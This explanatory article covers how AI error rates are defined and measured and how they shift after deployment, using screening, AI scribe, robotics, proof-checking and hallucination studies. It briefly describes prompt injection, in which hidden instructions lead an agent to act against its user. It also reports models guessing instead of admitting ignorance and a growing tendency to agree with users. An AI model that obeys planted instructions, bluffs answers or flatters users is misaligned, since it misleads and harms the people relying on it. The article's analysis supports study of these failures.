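# Error rates of AI systems and how they change after deployment

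## What an error rate measures

The error rate of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is the share of its outputs that are wrong, for a stated task, population of inputs and definition of "wrong". The term applies to specialised systems, which do one job such as reading mammograms or matching faces. It also applies to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which produce text in response to almost any request. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review written for governments, lists invented legal precedents, failed calculations and misclassified images among the known failures of AI systems. It says that existing techniques lower failure rates but cannot yet ensure the reliability that critical uses require.

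An error count is the number of wrong outputs, which equals the error rate times the volume of use. Someone deciding whether to trust a single answer needs the rate, while a hospital or court system that has to deal with every wrong answer also needs the count. Both can rise or fall after release even if nobody alters the system. The rate depends on what people feed into the system and how they set it up, and the count also depends on how much they use it.

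### Wrong by what standard

An output is wrong only against some standard of correctness, which somebody has to supply. For conventional software, that standard is a written specification. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) points out that language models have no such specification, and therefore treats a model's failure rate as conditional on the chosen definition of failure and scoring method.

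In practice the standard is usually the answer key of a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions, and answer keys contain mistakes. ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, has been the main test of image recognition for more than a decade. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) relabelled its test images and found that about 12% of the original labels were incorrect. A third of the images had more than one valid label, though the original key allows only one. A system that answers "computer keyboard" for a photograph of a desk is marked wrong if the key lists only "computer mouse". Under the new labels, the accuracy of language models that accept images rose by 5–6%, partly because the new scoring accepts any valid label.

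Physics benchmarks show a larger effect. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists examine answers that automatic scoring had marked wrong. The physicists attributed each case to a real mistake by the model, a correct answer that the grading program rejected, or a defective question or answer key. In one case the grading program gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6), although the key's answer, √6P/18, is the same quantity. Across three benchmarks built from public exercises and examinations, the physicists traced 148 of 152 apparent errors to the grader or the benchmark and the other four to the model.

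On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a test made of expert-written questions, the error rate of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol fell from 52.7% to 21.3% after physicists corrected the test, with no change to the model. The two rates do not cover the same questions, since only 116 of the original 202 remained. The physicists also reviewed only questions that the model had apparently failed on every attempt, so they could find right answers marked wrong but not wrong answers marked right. Some of the drop may come from this selection. Programming tests also mark some correct answers wrong. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of coding problems that models often failed, in which at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions.

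Whether a system is getting better or worse can even depend on the standard used. The Star's *How accurate are Google’s AI overviews?* (2026), an article first published by The New York Times, describes a test of the AI-written summaries that Google places above its search results. A startup called Oumi ran 4,326 searches in October 2025 and again in February 2026, after Google had upgraded the underlying model. Correct answers rose from 85% to 91%, but the share of correct answers not fully supported by their linked web pages also rose, from 37% to 56%. If an answer counts as right only when it is both true and fully supported by its links, the share of right answers fell from about 54% to 40%.

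### Errors, harm and misuse

An error rate counts wrong outputs regardless of their consequences. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* covers summaries of 100 hospital visits by two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The summaries left out relevant facts and contained hallucinations (false statements presented as fact), but the errors had, on average, a low potential for harm.

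Agents are language models that carry out a task in many steps with tools such as a browser. Most of their failures are benign and a few are catastrophic, according to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), so two agents with the same error rate may differ widely in the damage they do. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues therefore distinguish reliability from safety. For example, a machine that breaks down every week but always stops harmlessly is unreliable but safe.

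Deliberate misuse can cause harm without any error by the system. If a fraudster asks a model for a convincing fake invoice and gets one, the model has done what he requested. Attacks on the system itself are harder to classify. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or database, and an agent that reads them acts against its user's wishes. The user gets a wrong result, but how often this happens depends on how many attackers try and how skilled they are, which a test on ordinary inputs cannot measure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* therefore treats such attacks separately from unintended failures, and error rates in the ordinary sense cover only the unintended failures.

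### False alarms, misses and the threshold

Many specialised systems give a yes-or-no answer, and they can be wrong in two ways. A system produces a false positive when it reports something that is absent, such as a tumour in a healthy breast, and a false negative when it misses something that is present. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the system flags, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged. If 100 people have a tumour and the system flags 90 of them, its sensitivity is 90% and the other ten are false negatives.

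Behind the yes or no there is usually a score, and a person chooses the threshold above which the system reports a match or an alarm. A lower threshold catches more true cases and raises more false alarms. Take an invented screening system and 1,000 people, of whom 100 are ill:

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Missed cases | False alarms | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95% | 70% | 5 | 270 | 27.5% |
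| Middle | 85% | 90% | 15 | 90 | 10.5% |
| High | 60% | 98% | 40 | 18 | 5.8% |

The high threshold has by far the lowest error rate but misses 40 of the 100 ill people. Whether that is acceptable depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm, and both count equally in the error rate. Some real tests use a cut-off at the other extreme. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* describes a medical test with 98% sensitivity and 16% specificity at its cut-off. It misses two in every 100 people with the disease and wrongly flags 84 in every 100 without it.

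How to interpret an error rate also depends on the base rate, meaning how common the condition is among those examined. If only ten of the 1,000 people were ill, a device that never raised an alarm would be useless despite having an error rate of 1%. *Implications of the impact of prevalence on test thresholds and outcomes*, a paper on tuberculosis testing, explains that for any given sensitivity and specificity, the base rate determines how many cases a test misses and how many healthy people doctors treat needlessly. A threshold that suits one clinic may therefore be a poor choice for another with a different base rate.

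### A rate belongs to a system and its inputs

Medical teaching often treats sensitivity and specificity as stable traits of a test. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* treats them this way for practical purposes but acknowledges that they sometimes vary with the population. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, think this variation matters much more. They point out that most diseases are a matter of degree and most measurements are slightly off. A small measurement error can put a borderline person on the wrong side of the cut-off, but it doesn't change the result for someone far from it. The same test therefore makes more errors in a population with more borderline people.

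Usher-Smith and colleagues describe a hypothetical doctor who is considering a test for bacterial infection. One study compared patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic with patients from an orthopaedic clinic, two groups that are easy to tell apart, and found sensitivity and specificity of 97% each. Another study, in the general population, found 72% and 92%. If one in ten of the doctor's own patients is infected, a positive result would be right 78% of the time based on the first study's figures, but 50% based on the second's. These numbers come from simulations, but Usher-Smith and colleagues also cite a review of 23 meta-analyses in which about a third showed a statistically significant link between the base rate and sensitivity or specificity. Such links are common enough to make it unwise to apply a published figure to a new setting without checking it.

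*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* argues that one successful test never establishes how a model will perform elsewhere, because patients and measurement methods differ between places and change over time. Engineers call it a distribution shift when the data a model receives in use differ from the data used to train or test it. In its advice on testing AI, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology draws a related distinction between accuracy on a fixed set of benchmark questions and accuracy over the wider population of similar questions, according to the trade news site ExecutiveGov.

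Software engineers have a name for the mix of inputs that a program meets in use, the operational profile, and it leads to a simple formula. Divide the inputs into kinds. Write p for the share of use that falls on a kind, and e for the error rate on that kind. Then

overall error rate = p₁e₁ + p₂e₂ + … + pₖeₖ

where the shares add up to 1. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, apply this sum to a system that reads hazard statements for chemicals from an official European website. One of the models they tested, Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash, failed in none of 18 runs on substances with a single hazard statement and in 7 of 69 runs on substances with several. They assumed that 80% of use would fall on the harder substances. Taking the observed shares at face value, the overall error rate is 0.20 × 0% + 0.80 × 10.1%, or about 8%. If 80% of use fell on the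 easier substances, it would be about 2%. All seven failures came from one substance, so the figures are better evidence for the arithmetic than for the quality of the model.

### How a better system can have a worse error rate

Suppose a company runs a chatbot that answers tax questions, some simple and some hard. The company releases a new version that makes fewer errors on both kinds. Customers notice the improvement and start asking it more hard questions.

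| | Error rate, old version | Error rate, new version | Share of use before | Share of use after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple questions | 2% | 1% | 90% | 50% |
| Hard questions | 20% | 15% | 10% | 50% |

The old overall rate was 0.90 × 2% + 0.10 × 20% = 3.8%. The new one is 0.50 × 1% + 0.50 × 15% = 8.0%. The rate has more than doubled even though the chatbot now makes errors less often on both kinds of question. With the old mix of questions, the new version's rate would have been 2.4%, so the improvement lowered the rate by 1.4 percentage points and the larger share of hard questions raised it by 5.6. The new version has a higher overall rate than the old one did whenever hard questions make up more than 20% of use.

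This pattern, in which a trend within every group reverses when the groups are combined, is called Simpson's paradox. A change in the overall error rate is therefore weak evidence that a system has improved or deteriorated, unless the mix of inputs was also recorded.

Growth in use affects the number of errors even when the mix stays the same. If a translation service handles one million documents a year and gets 4% of them wrong, it makes 40,000 errors a year. If its error rate halved to 2% over the next few years while its use grew twentyfold, to 20 million documents a year, it would make 400,000 errors a year. The number of errors is the error rate multiplied by the volume, so halving the rate and multiplying the volume by 20 produces ten times as many errors.

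Growth on that scale is plausible. Pichai (2026) reports in *I/O 2026* that Google's systems processed 9.7 trillion tokens a month in 2024 and more than 3.2 quadrillion two years later, about 330 times as many. Tokens are the small units of data that models process, so part of the growth may reflect longer answers rather than more answers. Even if additional answers accounted for only a tenth of the growth, the error rate would have to fall to about a thirtieth of its old level to keep the number of errors steady.

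The Star estimates that Google's summaries give tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. Five trillion searches a year is about 570 million an hour, and a 9% error rate would make about 51 million of those answers wrong. This estimate assumes that every search produces a summary and that ordinary searches are as hard as the test questions. Google disputes the second assumption, saying that the test does not reflect what people search for. It also says that the answer key contains mistakes. Both objections are reasonable, but neither provides a better estimate.

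### Three questions that people often run together

It is easiest to show that a system makes some errors, because one confirmed error proves it. A long run of correct outputs cannot prove that the system will never make one, since a system with a low error rate can produce the same record.

Finding out whether an AI system errs less than the person or method it replaces requires testing both on the same inputs, by the same standard. Such comparisons are often missing. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* notes that the test of Google's summaries left open whether people would have found better answers through ordinary search results. The mix of inputs can also change which has the lower overall error rate, even if neither gets better or worse at any type of input. Suppose human advisers get 3% of simple tax questions and 10% of hard ones wrong,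 while a chatbot gets 1% of the simple ones and 15% of the hard ones wrong. When a tenth of the questions are hard, the advisers err on 3.7% of all questions and the chatbot on 2.4%. When half are hard, the advisers err on 6.5% and the chatbot on 8.0%.

An error rate is stable if it varies little across places, over time and from one attempt to the next. Google's summaries can give a right answer and a wrong one to the same query seconds apart. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) scores consistency separately from average success, because two agents that each succeed half the time can differ in how predictable they are. One may always complete the same half of its tasks, so its users can learn which work to keep for themselves. The other may complete every task in about half of its attempts, so a success today gives little assurance about the same task tomorrow.

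## Measured errors of specialised AI systems

Recent measurements have not found error-free AI even among specialised systems, where it should be easiest to find because their makers largely know in advance what inputs the systems will receive. Breast-screening software, medical transcription software, factory robots, face recognition and driverless cars all make mistakes. Some make fewer mistakes than the people who did the work before them, and others probably make more. The closest thing to an exception is output that a computer can check completely, such as a formal mathematical proof.

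### Breast screening in Sweden

Some of the strongest evidence comes from a Swedish trial of AI in mammography, the X-ray screening of breasts for cancer. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report randomly assigning 105,934 women to one of two kinds of screening, then excluding 19 of them. In the control group, two radiologists read every woman's images, as is standard. In the other group, software first scored the images for risk. One radiologist then read the images with low or intermediate scores, and two read those with high scores (*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*). The software also helped the radiologists spot suspicious findings. The trial therefore measured the errors of radiologists working with software, and provides little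 evidence about the software on its own.

Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers and missed about a fifth, while screening without AI detected 73.8%. If the two methods detected cancers equally well, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time.

The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the size of each group. The approximate counts below are based on those sizes and the published rates.

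| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | about 338 | about 262 |
| Cancers found between screenings | about 82 | about 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False alarms | about 790 | about 790 |
| Overall error rate | 1.6% | 1.7% |

Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so about 1.5% of the women without cancer had a false alarm. This favours the AI-supported method, because a lower threshold would normally find more cancers but also produce more false alarms. Even so, false alarms outnumbered the cancers found at screening by more than two to one. The overall error rate is almost useless here because so few women have cancer. Classifying every woman as cancer-free would give an error rate of about 0.8%, half that of either group.

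The trial's main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers found between screenings. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it, a reduction of 12%. But the 95% confidence interval runs from a reduction of 35% to an increase of 18%, so the trial does not show that AI lowers the number of interval cancers. Gommers and colleagues had decided in advance to accept an increase of less than 20%, and the trial met that standard. They also report, only as description, that the AI group had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer large ones (38 against 48).

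Sensitivity clearly improved although interval cancers did not clearly fall, because screening with AI found about 76 more cancers while only about 11 fewer appeared afterwards. In total, about 420 cancers came to light in the AI group and 355 in the control group, though random assignment should have given the groups similar numbers. Chance may account for part of the difference. Some women in the control group probably had cancers that stayed hidden beyond the follow-up period, in which case the true sensitivity of ordinary screening was below 73.8%. Some of the additional cancers may also have been so slow-growing that they would never have caused harm. Sensitivity counts finding such a cancer as a success, although the woman gains nothing from treatment.

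An interval cancer was not necessarily missed at the screening, since it may have been too small to see or may not have existed yet. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that this software correctly classifies about half of interval cancers, which suggests that many, though not all, left some trace in the images.

The miss rate also varied between patients. In women with extremely dense breasts, whose tissue can hide a tumour on an X-ray, sensitivity was 71.1% with AI and 60% without, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2026). Even with AI, screening missed more than a quarter of the cancers in this group. The Swedish control group is not an unusually weak human comparison, since Germany's screening programme, which also uses two readers, detected about 70–72% of cancers between 2011 and 2016.

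Software working alone may find more cancers but also raise more false alarms. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* compares an AI system with human readers on 115,973 cases from five screening services. The system detected 9.33 cancers per 1,000 women, against 7.54 for the first human reader, but it would have recalled 6.5% of women for further tests, against 5.5%. That is roughly five or six additional recalls for each additional cancer. In the Swedish trial, radiologists still read every image, which may be why false alarms did not rise there.

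### Medical notes and words that nobody said

The standard measure of error in speech recognition is the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. It counts every word equally, which makes it poorly suited to medicine. *WER is Unaware* (2025) gives the example of a patient who denies nausea and says he has "been feeling fine", which the transcript records as "it's sitting fine". This raises the word error rate, but a clinician would understand the same thing. One wrong word in the name of a drug may raise the rate less but matter far more.

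The word error rate is also undefined for recordings without speech, because the correct transcript contains zero words and the calculation divides by that number. Researchers therefore count any text produced for such a recording as an error. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites two earlier measurements for Whisper, a speech recognition program from OpenAI. Koenecke and colleagues found in 2024 that about 1% of transcriptions contained material that nobody had said, and that about 38% of these cases were potentially harmful or misleading. Barański and colleagues reported in 2025 that one version of Whisper produced text for 40.3% of clips with no speech in them, often stock phrases of the kind found in subtitles. The two figures are compatible because most recordings that people transcribe consist mainly of speech. Koenecke and colleagues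 also found more invented text in recordings with long pauses, so a clinic with slow or hesitant speakers can expect a higher rate than average.

Many doctors now use an AI scribe, which records the conversation with a patient and drafts the medical note. This adds a stage at which errors can arise, because a language model has to decide what belongs in the note. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, describe a two-month pilot in 2024 at the University of California, Davis. Thirty-one physicians used a scribe for 7,545 notes and assessed 356 of them. They looked for four kinds of error:

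- **Omissions**, meaning information that the physician would have included, in 18% of notes.
- **Hallucinations**, meaning inaccurate information that nobody had discussed, in 11.5%.
- **Accidental inclusions**, meaning real information from the visit that the scribe wrongly included or attributed to the wrong person, in 9.3%.
- **Bias**, meaning content or gaps that might lead to unfair treatment of vulnerable patients, in 1.1%.

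About two-thirds of the notes had no reported problem, and 19 notes (5.3%) contained an error that the physician thought could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it. One note wrongly recorded that the patient had diabetes, and another added an instruction to start taking aspirin. If the assessed notes were typical, the pilot produced about 400 drafts with errors this serious.

The physicians were volunteers and may not have been typical. They judged notes from their own visits, usually a few hours later and without comparing them with a recording, so they could easily have overlooked a plausible but invented detail. They also judged omissions by what they would have written themselves, so two physicians might count different numbers of errors in the same note.

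Tests with a known script don't depend on memory. Ontario's auditor general reviewed tests of 20 AI scribes that the province had approved for purchase. Each scribe had processed two simulated conversations between a doctor and a patient (Ars Technica, *Your doctor’s AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds*, 2026). All 20 had at least one problem. *Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes* (Canadian Healthcare Technology, 2026) reports that nine invented information, such as referrals for therapy or orders for blood tests, and 12 recorded a different drug from the one prescribed. The C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian research organisation, points out that the tests covered products in use up to the summer of 2025. Newer versions may do better.

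Nine of the 20 products (45%) produced a note with invented information for at least one of two conversations. If all the products were equally good and both conversations equally hard, about 26% of notes would contain inventions, which is still more than twice the 11.5% in California. The scripts may have been unusually hard and the products were different, but the testers were also more likely to notice inventions because they had the script in front of them.

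Error rates look lower still when they are counted per item. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* evaluates a scribe that uses video as well as sound to record which medicines a patient takes. In simulated interviews, 46 of 2,160 items, or about 2%, differed from a human scribe's record. If each note contained 20 such items and errors were independent, about a third of notes would have at least one error. A vendor could then truthfully advertise the same product as 98% accurate per item or as making an error in about a third of notes.

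Clinicians wrote better notes than AI scribes in the one direct comparison among these studies. UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) reports that researchers at the US Veterans Health Administration gave recordings of five standardised visits to 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians. Thirty raters scored the notes without knowing who or what had written them, and the human notes scored higher for every visit. The scores covered qualities such as organisation and usefulness as well as accuracy, so they do not give a human error rate. The clinicians were also writing for a study, and doctors who write notes between appointments may do worse.

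Some of the mistakes are also unlike human ones. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* reports that a scribe in a Dutch-speaking cardiology clinic turned the stomach medicine pantoprazole into "plantenzorg", which means "plant care". That mistake is easy to spot, but the physicians in California also found cases of the right drug with the wrong dose, which are much harder to notice.

### A robot on the production line

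In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics 2.5, a model that turns camera images and written instructions into movements of a robot's arms and hands. The company tested the model with Mercedes-Benz and the robot maker Apptronik on production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. A humanoid robot had to pick loose metal brackets out of bins and place them in containers in the order the line needed them. It succeeded 96% of the time, according to Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026).

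A failure rate of 4% is impressive for a humanoid robot in a working factory, but it is hard to interpret without details of the trials. 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a Chinese news report, notes that Google did not disclose the number of trials, their duration or the speed of the line. If the robot succeeded in 24 of 25 attempts, its long-run success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 80% to 99%, whereas 960 successes in 1,000 attempts would narrow the range to about 95% to 97%.

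The definition of an error matters just as much. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026) describes the 96% figure as a success rate for "pick-and-pack operations", which could mean single brackets or whole containers. If it means single brackets and a container holds ten, the robot would fill about two-thirds of containers without a mistake (0.96¹⁰ ≈ 0.66). Failures also differ in severity. A robot that drops a bracket and picks it up again loses a few seconds, while a wrong bracket that nobody notices may end up at the wrong car.

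The 96% is reported without a measured human rate for comparison. Abel (2026) says in *Google DeepMind presenta Gemini Robotics 2.5* that a human worker does this job with practically no errors, but gives no figures. The claim is plausible, because the work is simple and repetitive, and Google itself presents the trial as a proof of concept.

The model's factory result does not carry over to other jobs. In Google's own tests, it closed the lid of a toolbox in 93% of attempts (up from 0% for the previous model), took down a hanging cup and put it on a table in 75% (up from 29%), and swept rubbish into a dustpan in 52% (up from 0%), according to 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026).

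### Output that a machine can check

Mathematics provides the strongest counterexample to the claim that AI systems always make errors. Lean is a programming language in which people and AI models can write mathematical statements and proofs so precisely that a computer can check every step. A small program at its core, the kernel, accepts a proof only if each step follows from the axioms and earlier results by fixed rules. It rejects a proof with a gap, however persuasive the proof may seem to a human reader.

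When a proof assistant's kernel checks every proof, the reliability of an accepted proof does not depend on the reliability of the model that wrote it. Suppose a model writes 100 attempted proofs of a theorem and 99 are wrong. The kernel rejects those 99 and accepts the other one, which is as certain as if the model had succeeded on its first attempt. A weaker model may need more attempts and more computing time, or may never find a proof.

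The checker has to be almost perfect for this to work, and users depend on it more when the model fails more often. If a checker accepted every correct proof but also 1% of wrong ones, it would accept the one correct proof from the same 100 attempts and, on average, about one wrong one. About half of the accepted proofs would then be wrong.

Lean comes very close to what is needed, but its kernel could contain a bug. Users can reduce this risk by running a proof through a second checker that somebody else wrote. They also need to check which axioms a proof uses, because an added axiom could assume the result. Lean lets authors leave a step unproved with a placeholder, but it warns the user when a proof contains one.

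A wrongly stated theorem is a bigger problem, because the kernel checks only whether the proof establishes the formal statement. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two prime numbers. If someone writing it in Lean leaves out "prime", the statement becomes trivial, and the kernel will correctly accept a proof of it. Real slips are usually less obvious. In Lean's natural numbers, which have no negatives, 3 minus 5 equals 0, so a formula copied from a textbook may not mean what its author intended. Contradictory assumptions are worse still, because anything can be proved from them.

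The same thing can happen when people use Lean to prove that a program works. Suppose a programmer asks for a program that sorts a list of numbers but specifies only that the output must be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and Lean can prove it. The programmer also needed to require that the output contain the same numbers as the input.

When a machine checks a proof, the remaining risk is that the formal statement does not say what people meant, and somebody has to judge whether it does. This is still a gain because a statement is often far shorter than its proof, so an expert may need to read only a page of definitions and assumptions instead of hundreds of pages of argument. But the expert's judgement has its own error rate, which the proof checker cannot reduce.

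Most tasks have no comparable checker, because it is hard to give a computer both a complete rule for what counts as a correct output and all the facts needed to apply it. In mammography, the rule is simply that the system should flag a woman if and only if she has cancer, but the facts come from a biopsy, or from a diagnosis two years later. In the factory, a camera or scales could check whether the right brackets are in a container, but these instruments also make errors.

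Even writing the rule is hard for medical notes, because doctors disagree about what a note should include. Partial checks are still useful. Software that compares every drug in a note with a list of real medicines would catch "plantenzorg". It would miss an error by the video-based scribe, which recorded a combination of solifenacin and tamsulosin for a patient taking dutasteride and tamsulosin. Both combinations are real medicines, so only someone who knew what the patient was taking could spot the error.

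## Factual errors of language models across sizes and generations

No checker like Lean exists for most of the answers that language models give. Larger and newer models get more facts right, and the most accurate model of late 2026 also gives fewer wrong answers than the leading models of a year earlier. Progress has been less steady on questions that a model cannot answer. Some recent models nearly always decline them, but the most accurate one still gives a wrong answer, rather than declining, on more than half of the questions it does not get right.

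### Why error usually falls

A language model learns to predict the next token in a passage from the text before it. It assigns a probability to every possible token, and training adjusts its parameters, the numbers inside the model, to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over many tokens, and researchers measure it on text the model did not train on. A loss of 2.58 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 13 equally likely tokens.

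Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2020 that loss falls as a power law in the number of parameters, the amount of training text and the computation used. Under a power law, each doubling of the input cuts the loss by the same percentage. For parameters that was about 5%, provided there was enough text. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a fuller formula in 2022:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

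Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. No model can get below 1.69, because nobody can predict exactly how a text will continue. The computation needed is roughly proportional to N times D.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Relative computation | Avoidable loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 1 | 0.89 | 2.58 |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 100 | 0.44 | 2.13 |
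| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 10,000 | 0.22 | 1.91 |

Each hundredfold increase in computation halves the avoidable part of the loss. Later researchers have disputed the exact constants, but the evidence has largely supported the general relationship.

Many visible errors become less common as a model's loss falls. The best models gained 30 percentage points in one year on Humanity's Last Exam, according to Stanford HAI (2026). *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* (2025) compares 11 fairly small models in 30 languages and finds that those with 1.7 to 3 billion parameters hallucinated significantly more than those with 7 to 9 billion. The amount of text available in a language made no clear difference. The hallucination rate was lowest for Sindhi, which has only about 18,000 Wikipedia articles, and highest for Hebrew.

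Some errors disappear when a newer model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten trials it answered 2 or 3. Models process that word in chunks such as "EEP", which makes the individual letters hard to access. DeepSeek-R1, a newer reasoning model, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one.

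The newest language models hardly ever cite works that do not exist, according to a Stanford study described in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, a Russian news article by Губайловский. The study examined weaknesses that earlier research had found in language models. Nearly half of these weaknesses disappeared, on average 16 months after a paper first described them, but three grew worse, including the tendency to agree with whatever the user says.

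### Facts that are rare in the training text

A lower average loss does not necessarily mean fewer false statements, because individual facts barely affect the average. Suppose that a 1,000-token obituary gives a date of birth, and that a model assigns equal probability to all 365 days. If the date were a single token, the loss on it would be ln 365, or about 5.9, which would add 0.006 to the average loss. Slightly better predictions of the other 999 tokens would easily offset this.

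Obituaries do not say "date unknown", so training on them does not teach a language model to write that a date is unknown. When it cannot predict the date, it minimises loss by giving each day of the year a probability of 1/365. If it then has to write an obituary itself, it will pick one of those dates and almost certainly be wrong.

Kalai and colleagues turn this idea into a theorem about base models, meaning models that have learned to predict text but have had no further training as assistants. They assume that every statement in the training text is true, which favours the model. Their proof uses the model as a judge of short statements, half of them true and half of them random plausible falsehoods. The judge accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above a cut-off, namely 1 divided by the number of plausible falsehoods. Then

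share of generated statements that are false ≥ 2 × (judge's error rate) − V/E − δ

V/E is the number of true statements divided by the number of plausible false ones. It is small for birthdays, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, which is how far the model's probabilities differ from the frequencies in its training text. Ordinary training keeps δ small.

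The judge can make two kinds of mistake, and both lead to false output from the model. If it accepts a falsehood, the model has given that falsehood a fairly high probability and will sometimes produce it. If it rejects truths, then truths in the training text often fall below the probability cut-off, and a well-calibrated model must produce statements below the cut-off about as often as they appear in that text. Most of these will be false, because there are far too few true statements below the cut-off to account for that much probability. The factor of 2 arises because each kind of mistake can occur on only half of the statements being judged.

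The theorem gives a minimum error rate for arbitrary facts such as birthdays. Alan Turing showed that the share of observations occurring exactly once in a sample approximates the chance that the next observation will be something new. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, about 20% of further birthdays would belong to people the text never mentions, and a base model that imitates the text will invent dates for such people about as often. With 100 million training examples, the correction terms lower the guaranteed minimum from 20% to about 18%, and any miscalibration lowers it further. Adding parameters does not help with these facts, because the information is not in the text.

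The theorem does not make hallucination inevitable. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers could answer the questions those tools can handle and reply "I don't know" to the rest. It would never hallucinate, but it would be useless as a general predictor of text.

Another limitation is what counts as a fact. *Innovation* (2026) notes that an earlier version of the theory, by Kalai and Vempala, counts a statement as true only if the source documents contain it. By that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that isn't in Wikipedia, even a correct proof of a new theorem. The 2025 version avoids this by defining errors as plausible falsehoods.

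### How scoring rewards guessing

After a model learns to predict text, developers train it further to be a helpful assistant, and they could use this stage to teach it to admit ignorance. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it.

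Suppose two hypothetical models take a test of 100 questions, and both can answer the same 60. On the other 40, one model always responds "I don't know" and the other guesses, with a one-in-four chance of being right each time.

| | Model that declines | Model that guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 60 | 70 |
| Wrong answers | 0 | 30 |
| "I don't know" | 40 | 0 |
| Score with no penalty | 60 | 70 |
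| Score with 1 point off per wrong answer | 60 | 40 |
| Score with 3 points off per wrong answer | 60 | −20 |

The model that guesses scores higher under ordinary scoring, even though 30% of its answers are false. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. At a target of 75%, the deduction is 3 points (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3). An answer given with confidence c is then worth c − 3(1 − c) points on average, which is positive only if c is above 75%. A model therefore does best by answering only when its confidence exceeds the target.

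The arithmetic is sound, but it does not show how much of the hallucination in commercial models comes from scoring. Developers publish little about how benchmark results influence their training, and customers may also prefer a confident guess to a refusal. Still, results from later models support the argument's prediction that accuracy can rise while the tendency to guess stays the same or gets worse.

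### Cases in which errors grew

Larger models do worse on some tasks, a pattern called inverse scaling. An early example is TruthfulQA (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), a set of questions about topics on which many people hold false beliefs. The largest models were generally the least truthful, probably because models that predict human writing better also reproduce popular myths better. McKenzie and colleagues then ran a public contest to find more such tasks and described 11 winners in 2023. One winning task tells the model to redefine π as 462 and then asks for the first digit of π. Larger models were more likely to answer 3 instead of 4.

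The contest selected tasks because they showed inverse scaling, so its results don't measure how common the effect is. When Wei and colleagues at Google ran the 11 winning tasks on a larger model, performance recovered on six and continued to fall on four.

In a 2024 Nature paper, Zhou and colleagues compared older and newer models from three families, including OpenAI's GPT models and Meta's LLaMA. The tasks included addition, anagrams and questions about geography and science. Larger models with more training as assistants gave more right answers. They also avoided far fewer questions, and many of the earlier non-answers became wrong answers. The study found no level of difficulty at which users could rely on the models completely.

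One objection is that the oldest models often avoided questions only by producing irrelevant text, so the disappearance of avoidance was hardly a loss of caution. The study also included no model newer than 2023. But its finding about easy questions has held up. In a December 2026 Google DeepMind test of how often models get easy questions right on every attempt, the best model scored 92.4%, as Rojas (2026) reports in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*.

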